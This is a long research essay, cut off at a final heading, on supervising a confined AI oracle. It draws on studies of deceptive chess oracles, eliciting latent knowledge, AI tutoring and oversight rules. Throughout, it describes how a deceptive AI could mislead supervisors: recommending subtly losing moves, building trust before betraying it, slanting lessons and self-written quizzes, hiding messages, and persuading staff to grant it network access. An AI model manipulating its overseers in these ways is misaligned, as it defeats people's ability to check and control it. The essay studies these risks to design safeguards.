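A supervisor may have only one adviser and no opponent to expose its lies. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this situation with chess, where machines are already far better than people. Before each game, a player would be randomly assigned either a friendly oracle, designed to help them win, or a deceptive one, designed to make them lose. The player would know how likely each kind was but not which one they had. Deceptive oracles would be common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

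Miller and colleagues would first train an AI to act as the advised player, since training requires a huge number of games. They would then measure how low the chance of a friendly oracle must fall before the player ignores its advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%, because it would mean that even a careful player can get little value from an untrusted adviser. Researchers could also vary the length of the messages and let the player ask questions.

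To measure the oracle's influence, they would have the player choose a move before seeing its advice. The player could then keep that move or switch only to one the oracle suggested. Supervisors could easily copy this by writing down their own answer to each question before reading the AI's.

A deceptive oracle has to recommend moves that look good but lose several turns later, because the player would stop listening if the moves were obviously terrible. To do this, it must predict which mistakes people will overlook. It might also give good advice at first to gain the player's trust, though this could leave the player in such a strong position that later bad advice does no harm.

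A friendly oracle has a problem too. The best move sometimes looks bizarre, and a player who suspects deception may reject it. The oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand. Explaining the better move won't necessarily help, because a deceptive oracle can offer an equally plausible explanation for a bad one. People who follow only advice they understand would be safer, but they would lose some of the benefit of consulting a superior player. (They could understand more moves if they learned new chess concepts from an AI, but then they would have to trust its teaching.)

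In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong played a few informal games along these lines, called Deception Chess. A weaker player took advice from several stronger ones, some of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. Such games need few resources and can reveal which deceptive tactics work on people, but a handful of games between volunteers isn't enough to establish how often those tactics work.

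Chess is probably easier for the person taking advice than most real questions are. The game ends within hours, and a chess program can then identify the bad moves, whereas some bad decisions outside chess are never discovered.

### People judging an adviser that is usually right

A deceptive adviser that is right most of the time would be harder to catch. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice ordinary mistakes by an adviser that is usually right. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with an older OpenAI model, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's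 four questions correctly.

People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. If they had always accepted the model's original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways. But the overall results imply that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers. At these rates, checking is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A foundation choosing between similar projects might do better to accept the advice without checking it, while an engineer deciding whether to give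 an AI network access should be willing to reject many good answers to avoid one bad one.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before their conversation. They were more often right when the model's original answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Seeing both sides may therefore be most useful when the main concern is a rare but serious error.

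In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research a model's answers online. They became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. One group also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims, but it gave them no overall advantage. An engineer researching an alloy can easily find pages that seem to support the oracle's answer. She will learn more from a test that the answer could fail, such as putting a sample in the freezer to see if it cracks.

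## Can an AI teach its supervisors without steering their judgement?

An engineer will think to put a sample in the freezer only if she knows that some metals turn brittle in the cold. An AI that knows more about metals could teach her this, but she would then judge the AI partly using what it had taught her.

### A lesson and a quiz before approval

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that AI systems should need a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI might have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

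Schulman called this a preliminary idea and pointed out several flaws. It would slow everything down, so people would want to drop it. Regulators might also use the approval rule to stop AI systems from doing work they should be able to do.

A confined AI might also teach dishonestly. Supervisors confine an AI because they don't yet know whether it is honest, and under this scheme it would write the proposal, the lesson and the quiz. Schulman was thinking of AI systems that already do roughly what people intend, which would presumably be honest teachers. He worried that people would hand these systems more and more decisions because the systems are faster.

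The quiz would still have some value. An engineer who approves a furnace design after reading only the first page will probably fail the quiz, and her wrong answers will show which parts she needs to read.

### Could an honest AI teach people everything it knows?

Even an honest teacher might be unable to pass on everything it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. People choose actions for which the predicted video shows the diamond in place. But some of those actions would replace the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense know about the swap, even though the video doesn't show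 it.

Christiano and colleagues want to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the predictor's knowledge. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that honestly translates the predictor's knowledge scores no better than one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give different answers only when the video would fool the person, which is when supervisors most need the truth.

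One strategy is to have AI assistants help people learn new science, so that they are harder to fool. People then use what they learned to stage subtler kinds of tampering and label these cases correctly. A reporter that copies the beliefs of an untaught person would get these cases wrong, so training would favour the honest reporter.

The report then gives a counterexample. Gradient descent, the process that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than people need, even with AI help. Suppose the predictor has learned an obscure fact about transistors that lets an innocent-looking series of actions corrupt the camera's memory. Teaching people this fact might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. A reporter that copies the beliefs of the best-taught people available would then pass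 every training case and still miss the attack. Similarly, an AI that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computing power to train than one that only predicts the shape.

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they want a solution that adds little to the cost of training the AI. Teaching could therefore still help supervisors who can go slowly and who reject any plan they can't follow after a course. But the counterexample works even though the report assumes that the assistants describe their findings as honestly as they can, so an engineer who has passed an honest course still can't assume that she would recognise every dangerous plan.

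### Teaching grandmasters with chess positions

Chess experts have already learned ideas from a machine that were apparently new to them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for concepts people might not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

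They found the concepts in four steps:

1. They picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger along the chosen line.
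3. They used examples of each pattern to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in such positions. They kept a pattern only if this version then did better on examples it hadn't seen. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the pattern better than activity from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than two in every hundred survived both filters.

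In the second step, a concept is a list of numbers, *v*, with one number for each unit in a layer of the network. The method finds the *v* with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, for which

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity at move *t* of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a worse one. Keeping the total small makes most of the numbers zero, so each concept depends on relatively few units. (For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.)

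Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, four for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no explanations, and nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
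| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king. It could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

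This is close to the safest possible way for an AI to teach. AlphaZero output only moves, so it couldn't argue or flatter. It had no information about people and no goal that the grandmasters' opinions could affect. The researchers used their own procedure to choose the concepts and randomly split the puzzles between the lesson and the test. A tutor that teaches in words usually controls all of these choices. Chess also has definite results, so a player who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can try it against another strong program. The advised player lacks this check in the games with deceptive oracles that Miller and colleagues proposed.

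Even this test partly measured agreement with the teacher, because it counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a minor flaw in chess, since AlphaZero's moves are usually better than anyone else's. A more serious weakness is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied other material. The players may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who routinely look for unusual ideas.

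The researchers also struggled to put the concepts into words, and warned that their descriptions may be incomplete. A grandmaster can use an idea that nobody can state, because the game will show whether it works. But suppose an engineer studies hundreds of examples from an AI and comes to feel that a certain kind of furnace design is sound. If she can't say why, her colleagues will find it hard to tell whether she has learned something true or picked up the AI's preference.

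*Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a short note on using models as teachers, names chess as one of the few obvious tasks for studying a machine that outperforms its pupils. Mathematics is now another, because mathematicians are trying to learn from a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although computers have already confirmed the result.

### Lessons that a teacher approves first

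*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial of an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. A person read each of the tutor's messages before the pupils saw it. The tutor was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model tuned for teaching. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform.

When pupils got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave them help. Of the 165 pupils, 91 received only pre-written hints, while the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor to write the messages or LearnLM to draft them. One of 17 qualified teachers approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM draft before the pupil saw it.

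The teachers approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without changes, or 76.4% including those where they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. They most often edited because of pace: LearnLM kept prompting pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and some pupils became fed up.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on second try | Right on any later question in the unit | Right on first question of the next unit |
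| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a teacher checking | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best evidence of learning, because the next unit covered a new topic. In that column, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no real difference. LearnLM also worked together with a teacher, so these results can't show how well pupils would have done with LearnLM alone.

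After the trial, the teachers found no harmful content and only five factual errors (0.1% of all drafts). But they looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, so the count would not include any error they had overlooked in a message they approved unchanged. Supervisors of a confined AI could get a better estimate by having a second person reread a random sample of approved messages, or by adding a few deliberate errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

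Reviewing was also relatively easy because the teachers knew the mathematics, and the platform already had the correct answer to each question and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception. A reviewer who knows less than the AI can still remove flattery, irrelevant remarks and requests for more access, but may not be able to tell whether the lesson is true.

The AI influenced the reviewers too. Of the five teachers interviewed, three said they had learned something about teaching from LearnLM, and one said she had started to feel disappointed when a session came without its suggestions. The teachers' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. This may have been entirely reasonable, since the lessons went well. But a person who reads every message from a confined AI to protect its pupils is as exposed to its influence as they are, so the organisation should track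 the reviewers' opinions as well.

### What pupils can do without the AI

Pupils can do well while an AI is helping them and still learn very little. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. One group used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, a second used a version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of solutions, and a third had no AI. Compared with the group without AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutoring version. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had one. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but the higher practice grades of pupils who used it were a poor guide to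 what they could do alone.

In newer studies, the effect of AI on learning has depended heavily on how people used it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, whose average was 56.3%. A week later, they still led by 3.9 points.

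The benefit lasted for students who mainly asked the AI for explanations, but faded for those who had it write the essay. This second comparison is much weaker, because students chose how to use the AI, and probably fewer than ten of them used it only to do the work. It does suggest why an ordinary chatbot helped these undergraduates but harmed the Turkish pupils. Most of the undergraduates asked for explanations, while many of the pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", in Bastani and colleagues' term.

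Skilled adults can have the same problem. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had help from AI did much worse on a later test without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people who had used AI for mathematics and reading tasks gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked alone. Giving up sooner could be a serious weakness in a supervisor, since checking an AI's work often means sticking with a tedious problem.

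Well-designed AI lessons can improve test scores. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students, in which AI tools designed by the students' own instructors improved results on supervised, in-person exams. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour with one of several AI tutors, an hour with an expert human tutor and an hour of unrelated videos. The 2,383 participants took tests modelled on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. The AI tutors raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, and their results were statistically equivalent to those of the human tutors overall, though not in the verbal section alone.

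A confined AI should give its supervisors hints and explanations instead of doing their work for them. This would make them less dependent on the AI, but it could still steer them. Even a tutor that only asks questions can steer supervisors through its choice of questions, for example by always asking about a forecaster's average error and never about its largest error.

### When the teacher writes the quiz

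Suppose an AI teaches two engineers a course on furnace design and then gives them a quiz with 20 questions. Sixteen have factual answers. The other four cover claims that the AI slanted in its own favour, such as the claim that average error is the best way to judge a forecaster. Both engineers learn the facts. One accepts everything in the course and scores 20. Her colleague notices the slant in the four claims, answers those questions as he thinks best and scores 16.

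If the pass mark is 18, the engineer who was misled qualifies to approve the AI's proposal, and the colleague who noticed the problem does not. An examiner who knew the right answers would have given the engineer 16 and the colleague 20. A quiz written by the teacher can therefore be worse than no quiz, because it can systematically exclude the people most likely to object.

Education researchers have long known that tests favour whoever designed the lessons, even when nobody intends to deceive. *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (Slavin and Madden, 2009) distinguishes tests of material that only the experimental group studied from tests of material that both groups studied equally. Slavin reports in HuffPost that, in reading studies, programmes improved scores by an average of 0.51 standard deviations on tests closely matched to their own content and 0.06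 on other tests. Another HuffPost article describes an analysis of hundreds of reading and mathematics studies, in which the average improvement was 0.52 on tests that researchers or developers had made and 0.19 on independent ones.

Part of the gap may be innocent, since a test that covers exactly what a course taught will detect more of what pupils learned. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, an analysis of 30 studies, found a smaller gap of 0.24 standard deviations, which fell to 0.15 after allowing for differences in how the teaching affected results on individual questions. But these developers wanted their pupils to learn, and an AI seeking its pupils' approval could skew a quiz much further.

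Schulman's quiz would be safer if it measured understanding separately from agreement. It could ask the engineer to state what the proposal claims, give the best objection to it, and say in a separate answer whether they believe it. Someone who hadn't taken the AI's course would mark the answers, and an engineer who understood the proposal but rejected it would pass.

### Designing a better test

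To find out whether an AI's course improves its supervisors' judgement, an organisation could run a trial much like StudentBench. Former GRE examiners wrote new questions for that study, and neither the human nor the AI tutors saw the final test. For a confined AI, the trial could work like this:

1. People who have not taken the course write two sets of problems. Wherever possible, experiments supply the answers. Some of the problems are flawed designs, and the engineers have to find the flaw.
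2. Every engineer solves one set and records their opinions on disputed questions in the subject, on how far to trust the AI, and on which of its requests to grant.
3. A random draw assigns them to the AI's course, a course on the same subject taught by people, or an unrelated course of the same length.
4. Everyone solves the other set without AI and records their opinions again. They do this once more a month later, with new problems.

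Half the engineers should start with each set, in case one is harder. The people marking the answers shouldn't know who took which course.

The group taught by people serves as a control, because any good course changes opinions. An engineer who learns how metals fail in the cold should become more worried about cold. If both courses make engineers equally worried, the cause probably isn't anything specific to the AI's teaching. If only the engineers taught by the AI decide that the firm can stop running its freezer tests, someone should investigate why.

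Even then, the AI may have taught them something true that the human teachers didn't know, as AlphaZero apparently did with the grandmasters. The organisation could investigate by showing every engineer twenty of the AI's answers, ten of them wrong, and asking which they would act on. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Result after the course | Taught by the AI | Taught by people | Unrelated course |
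| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside problems solved | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| Trust in the AI, from 0 to 100 (40 in every group before) | 65 | 42 | 40 |
| Correct AI answers accepted, out of 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, out of 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The AI was the better teacher of metallurgy, but the engineers it taught became worse at rejecting its mistakes. An organisation that looked only at the first row would have expanded the course, while one that looked at all four could keep the AI's lessons on metals and have people teach engineers how to judge the AI.

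The trial would need enough engineers to detect a change in opinion. In Kalla's field experiment, the openly persuasive conversation shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 121 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift that large if they ask for opinions only afterwards. If they also ask beforehand, and the earlier answers predict the later ones well (a correlation of 0.8), they need about 44 per group.

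Many organisations could find 132 engineers for three groups, but a trial of that size would miss subtler influence. Detecting a shift as small as the 0.034 standard deviations that Kalla's quiet chatbot produced would take almost 4,900 people per group, even if their opinions were recorded beforehand. A small slant could still matter if the AI taught the same engineers for years, so the organisation would have to keep measuring and pool the results.

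The AI might also teach honestly during its trial period and start to slant its lessons later. Supervisors could make this harder by not telling it which courses they will test. They should avoid using the test scores as its reward, because it would then learn to teach whatever tends to be on the tests. Some engineers should learn only from people, because if everyone eventually takes the AI's course, nobody will be left to write test problems independently of what it taught.

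The test is weakest on the subjects where supervisors most need a teacher. If an AI teaches them about alloys, experiments can show whether their new opinions are better than their old ones. If it teaches them how to control advanced AI, as I. J. Good hoped a docile machine would, perhaps nobody knows the right answers to the examination. The organisation could still measure how much the supervisors' opinions had changed, but not whether they had improved.

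## Who should see the answers, and under what rules?

An organisation can decide who talks to a confined AI, what they may ask and what they may do afterwards, even when nobody can tell whether the AI has improved its supervisors' opinions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed such rules in their 2012 paper on oracles. They would ban long undirected conversations and keep questions narrow, checkable and reversible. The organisation would publish its list of questions in advance, and nobody could ask the oracle a question until 90% of the voters had approved it.

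### Rules for asking

An engineer who chats with an AI all afternoon reveals her worries to it and lets it choose the next subject. The ban on undirected conversation prevents this and makes it harder for her to grow attached to the AI. The ban does the most harm in tutoring, because pupils learn by asking about whatever confuses them. A fixed syllabus might keep most of the protection. Under one, the engineer could ask anything about brittleness this week, but a question about the firm's budget would have to wait for a vote.

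The question "Will this alloy survive a night at forty below zero?" is narrow, a freezer can settle it, and a wrong answer would waste a few samples. "How should we reorganise the foundry?" meets none of these criteria, since the answer could be about anything, no quick test would settle it, and the firm couldn't easily rehire people it had dismissed. Reversibility also depends on what people do with the answer. A firm can easily undo an order for fifty kilograms of an alloy, but not a bridge built from it. The rule excludes many of the questions for which people would most want a superior adviser, such as which research to pursue over the next twenty years.

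Publishing the list lets outsiders object before anyone asks a question, and makes it harder for a supervisor to slip in a question about share prices for private profit. But it also reveals to competitors what the firm is working on. The firm could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the question and some random text. Nobody could work out the question from the code, but the firm could later prove that it hadn't changed a word. However, outsiders would lose their chance to object.

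The nine-tenths vote protects against a majority that is careless or that the AI has won over. Suppose ten people vote independently, each with an 80% chance of approving a certain harmful question and a 95% chance of approving a certain useful one.

| Question | Chance of passing with six votes | Chance of passing with nine votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 97% | 38% |
| Useful | Over 99.9% | 91% |

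The higher threshold stops most of the harmful questions and few of the useful ones. It would stop fewer harmful questions if the same answer had misled all ten voters.

It also lets any two of the ten block a question. An AI that had won over two voters could block the questions most likely to expose it, such as one the supervisors have since learned the true answer to. Audit questions should need far fewer votes, and perhaps any single member should be able to ask one.

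### Who reads, and who decides

*The AGI Containment Problem* discusses which of an AI's outputs are safe to look at, and for whom. This depends partly on how persuasive the AI might be. The paper also classes an output as safer if the AI controls it less directly or optimised it for a known goal other than persuasion. By this standard, the result of freezing an alloy that the AI picked is safer to look at than the AI's essay on why it picked that alloy.

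Babcock rates publishing an output as a much bigger risk than showing it to developers. One reason is the number of readers. If one person in a thousand would act on a dangerous suggestion, the chance that any of three developers would do so is about 0.3%, but among 100,000 public readers we should expect about a hundred people to act on it. The organisation also knows who its developers are, so it can ask what they concluded and withdraw their access. It can't withdraw a published answer, and if the text hides a message for a particular outsider, that person can now read it.

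However, publishing the answers brings in more people to find mistakes. Dozens of people helped to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having to read it or be persuaded by it. An organisation could likewise publish the claims that programs or experiments can test and keep the AI's arguments for them private.

Inside the organisation, the people who read the AI's answers shouldn't be the ones who grant it permissions. If the AI convinced an engineer that it should have more permissions, the engineer would then have to persuade someone who hadn't read its argument. For a similar reason, banks separate traders from the staff who record their trades. At Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995, Nick Leeson was in charge of both trading and record-keeping in Singapore and hid losses of more than £800 million.

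Separating the person who grants permissions from the people who read the AI's answers is a weak safeguard if that person just trusts the engineer's enthusiasm. The person granting permissions should see what the AI or the engineer wants, what independent tests found, and the best objection raised, but none of the AI's own words. They will sometimes refuse a good request, though, because they know less about metals than the people reading the answers.

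Having several readers helps most when they give their verdicts before any discussion, as in Carro and colleagues' debates.

Some evidence on rotating staff comes from research on corruption. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) describes a laboratory game in which firms could bribe officials. When firms and officials were paired anew each round, firms paid less in bribes and officials made fewer harmful decisions than when the pairs stayed the same. Rotation worked by breaking up relationships in which each side returned the other's favours. It might similarly limit a supervisor's attachment to an AI, but it would do little to protect a supervisor from a single convincing answer. Rotation also exposes more people to the AI. An organisation that used three readers at a time and replaced them every month would expose 36 people in a year, and few of them would have time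 to learn how the AI slants its answers.

Warnings can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that a general warning about misleading news reduced people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Supervisors who hear only that "this AI may deceive you" could similarly reject good answers along with bad ones. A more specific warning, such as "it tends to leave out the cost of maintenance", at least tells them what to look for.

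### Rewriting and recording

A person or a second AI could also rewrite the AI's answers before readers see them, putting the facts in a standard order, deleting praise and requests, and replacing "just $8,900" with "$8,900". This would remove most of the slant that Giannouris and colleagues measured, which came mainly from order and wording. It might also destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. Rewriting wouldn't have protected the foundation that funded the worst of ten proposals, because that AI misled the staff by choosing which true facts to give them.

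The rewriter can introduce its own mistakes. If it is an AI, the first AI's text may influence it, or the two may share a slant. A person who rewrites the answers has to read them first, so they are at least as exposed as the teachers who checked LearnLM's messages. The organisation should keep the original text so that an auditor can compare the two versions.

When a filter rejects an answer, it is safer for supervisors to end the session and find out what went wrong than to ask again. Suppose the AI slants every answer and the filter catches 90% of them. If supervisors ask again after each rejection, there is a better than even chance that a slanted answer will get through within seven attempts.

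Babcock lists accurate log files among the things an AI container must guarantee. A full record of every session lets an auditor look for patterns across fifty answers that no single reader would notice, such as a slight preference for one supplier. The AI must not be able to alter the record. The auditor also has to avoid reading fifty persuasive arguments in a row, since that would expose the auditor to more of the AI's influence than anyone else. The auditor could avoid most of this exposure by using a program to count recommendations, requests and named suppliers.

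### One session, from question to decision

Suppose a firm has a catalogue of 800 alloys and needs one that stays tough in the cold.

1. An engineer proposes asking which alloy is most likely to survive a night at forty below zero, and her ten colleagues approve the question by nine votes to one. The AI may already have influenced them, if one of its earlier answers is the reason they blame the alloy and not the furnace.
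2. An operator types the approved question. Adding "we were hoping for number 512" would invite the AI to agree.
3. The AI recommends number 512 and gives three reasons. It adds that with last year's furnace records, it could also predict which batches will fail next winter.
4. A rewriter passes on the recommendation and the three reasons in plain words, and sends the remark about furnace records to whoever handles requests for access. The AI has still chosen which reasons the readers see.
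5. Three engineers, who wrote down their own choices beforehand, read the answer separately. Each records a verdict and an objection before they talk. Two accept number 512. The third prefers number 77 and objects that alloys like 512 often crack at the welds.
6. A technician who hasn't seen the answer freezes samples of both alloys and ten others picked at random, all marked only with letters. Numbers 512 and 77 survive. The AI's words can't affect this result, but an alloy that fails after two hundred cold nights would also pass.
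7. A manager who has read none of the AI's text sees the test results and the objection about welds. She orders fifty kilograms of each surviving alloy for a longer trial with welded joints.

If the manager had instead heard two enthusiastic engineers explain the AI's three reasons, she might have ordered number 512 for a bridge. But as many as eighteen people have worked on a question that a chatbot would answer in seconds. Few organisations would do this for every question, and organisations will be tempted to skip steps once the AI has been right for a few months. They could use a shorter procedure for low-stakes, reversible decisions and keep the full one for decisions such as the request for furnace records, which would give the AI new information.

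### What developers and regulators require

Most rules that developers have published on manipulation protect the public from people who misuse a model. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the threshold as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to an extent that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. To study this, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI not explicitly told to do so, or a comparison condition with no AI, then measures changes in what they believe and do.

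Google DeepMind classes this threshold as a misuse risk and requires safeguards on a model that reaches it only when releasing the model externally. It relies on background checks and access restrictions to address misuse by its own employees. A confined AI that only its developers consult could therefore reach the threshold without triggering the safeguards required for external release. Google DeepMind does assess high-risk internal use of models that might be able to get around basic oversight. Persuading a supervisor to do something could count as getting around oversight, but the safeguards listed for this case, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, don't include protecting the staff who read the model's answers. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

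The company recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself. This is plausible for a campaign aimed at millions of voters, but if an AI persuades a supervisor to connect it to the internet, the harm could happen within hours.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of its main categories of severe risk because it decided that persuasion didn't meet the criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its guidance for models, its ban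 on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading the risk was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, and added that the risk is hard to evaluate before release. Terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with customers who run propaganda campaigns, but they can't restrain a model that is itself persuading the company's own engineers.

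OpenAI's framework covers some related risks. The company studies whether models can undermine their safeguards, for instance through deception, and treats social engineering as part of a model's ability to act independently over long periods. It also requires safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only hacking ability triggers them. A model that was very persuasive but mediocre at hacking would therefore not trigger them.

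In the European Union, developers who sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers. An engineer who decides whether an AI gets network access could well be such a decision-maker. However, the legal duties behind the code apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they would generally not cover an AI that never leaves its developer's building.

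OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both this code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI has set three levels of danger each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it thinks is best handled mainly by monitoring models after release. Such monitoring can't help with a model the company never releases. The document does cover internal use in some cases, but only for risks from models that circumvent oversight. A regulator could argue that circumventing oversight includes persuading the overseers, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

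Developers also write rules for the models themselves, and these come closer to protecting staff. In its January 2026 constitution for general-access Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. The same standard applies to Claude's dealings with Anthropic. But the constitution may not cover specialised or experimental models, which a developer might have more reason to confine.

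OpenAI made human agency one of five core values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that lets a model point out things a person would probably want to consider, such as whether they will regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself, and a new section tells models to support oversight and correction. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

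The Model Spec and the constitution describe how a trustworthy model should treat its supervisors, but an organisation that confines an AI doesn't yet know whether the AI follows them. Auditors could use both documents as a standard when they read the session records. The supervisors still need rules of their own, because an AI that violates the documents may do so in ways its readers don't notice.

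The closest thing to such a staff rule comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own research, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors check tool-using models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. When a monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These monitors might not detect a model that persuaded a researcher to give it more access, but supervisors could adopt the same default, refusing any request for more access until someone who hadn't read the AI's case for it had found an independent reason to agree.

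## What are the main arguments against relying on a confined AI?

Rules like these work only if someone can tell a safe request from a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program could reliably do this for a superintelligent AI. The paper first circulated in 2016, but the journal version got far more attention, and many press accounts treated it as proof that nobody can make a complex AI safe.

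### From halting to harm

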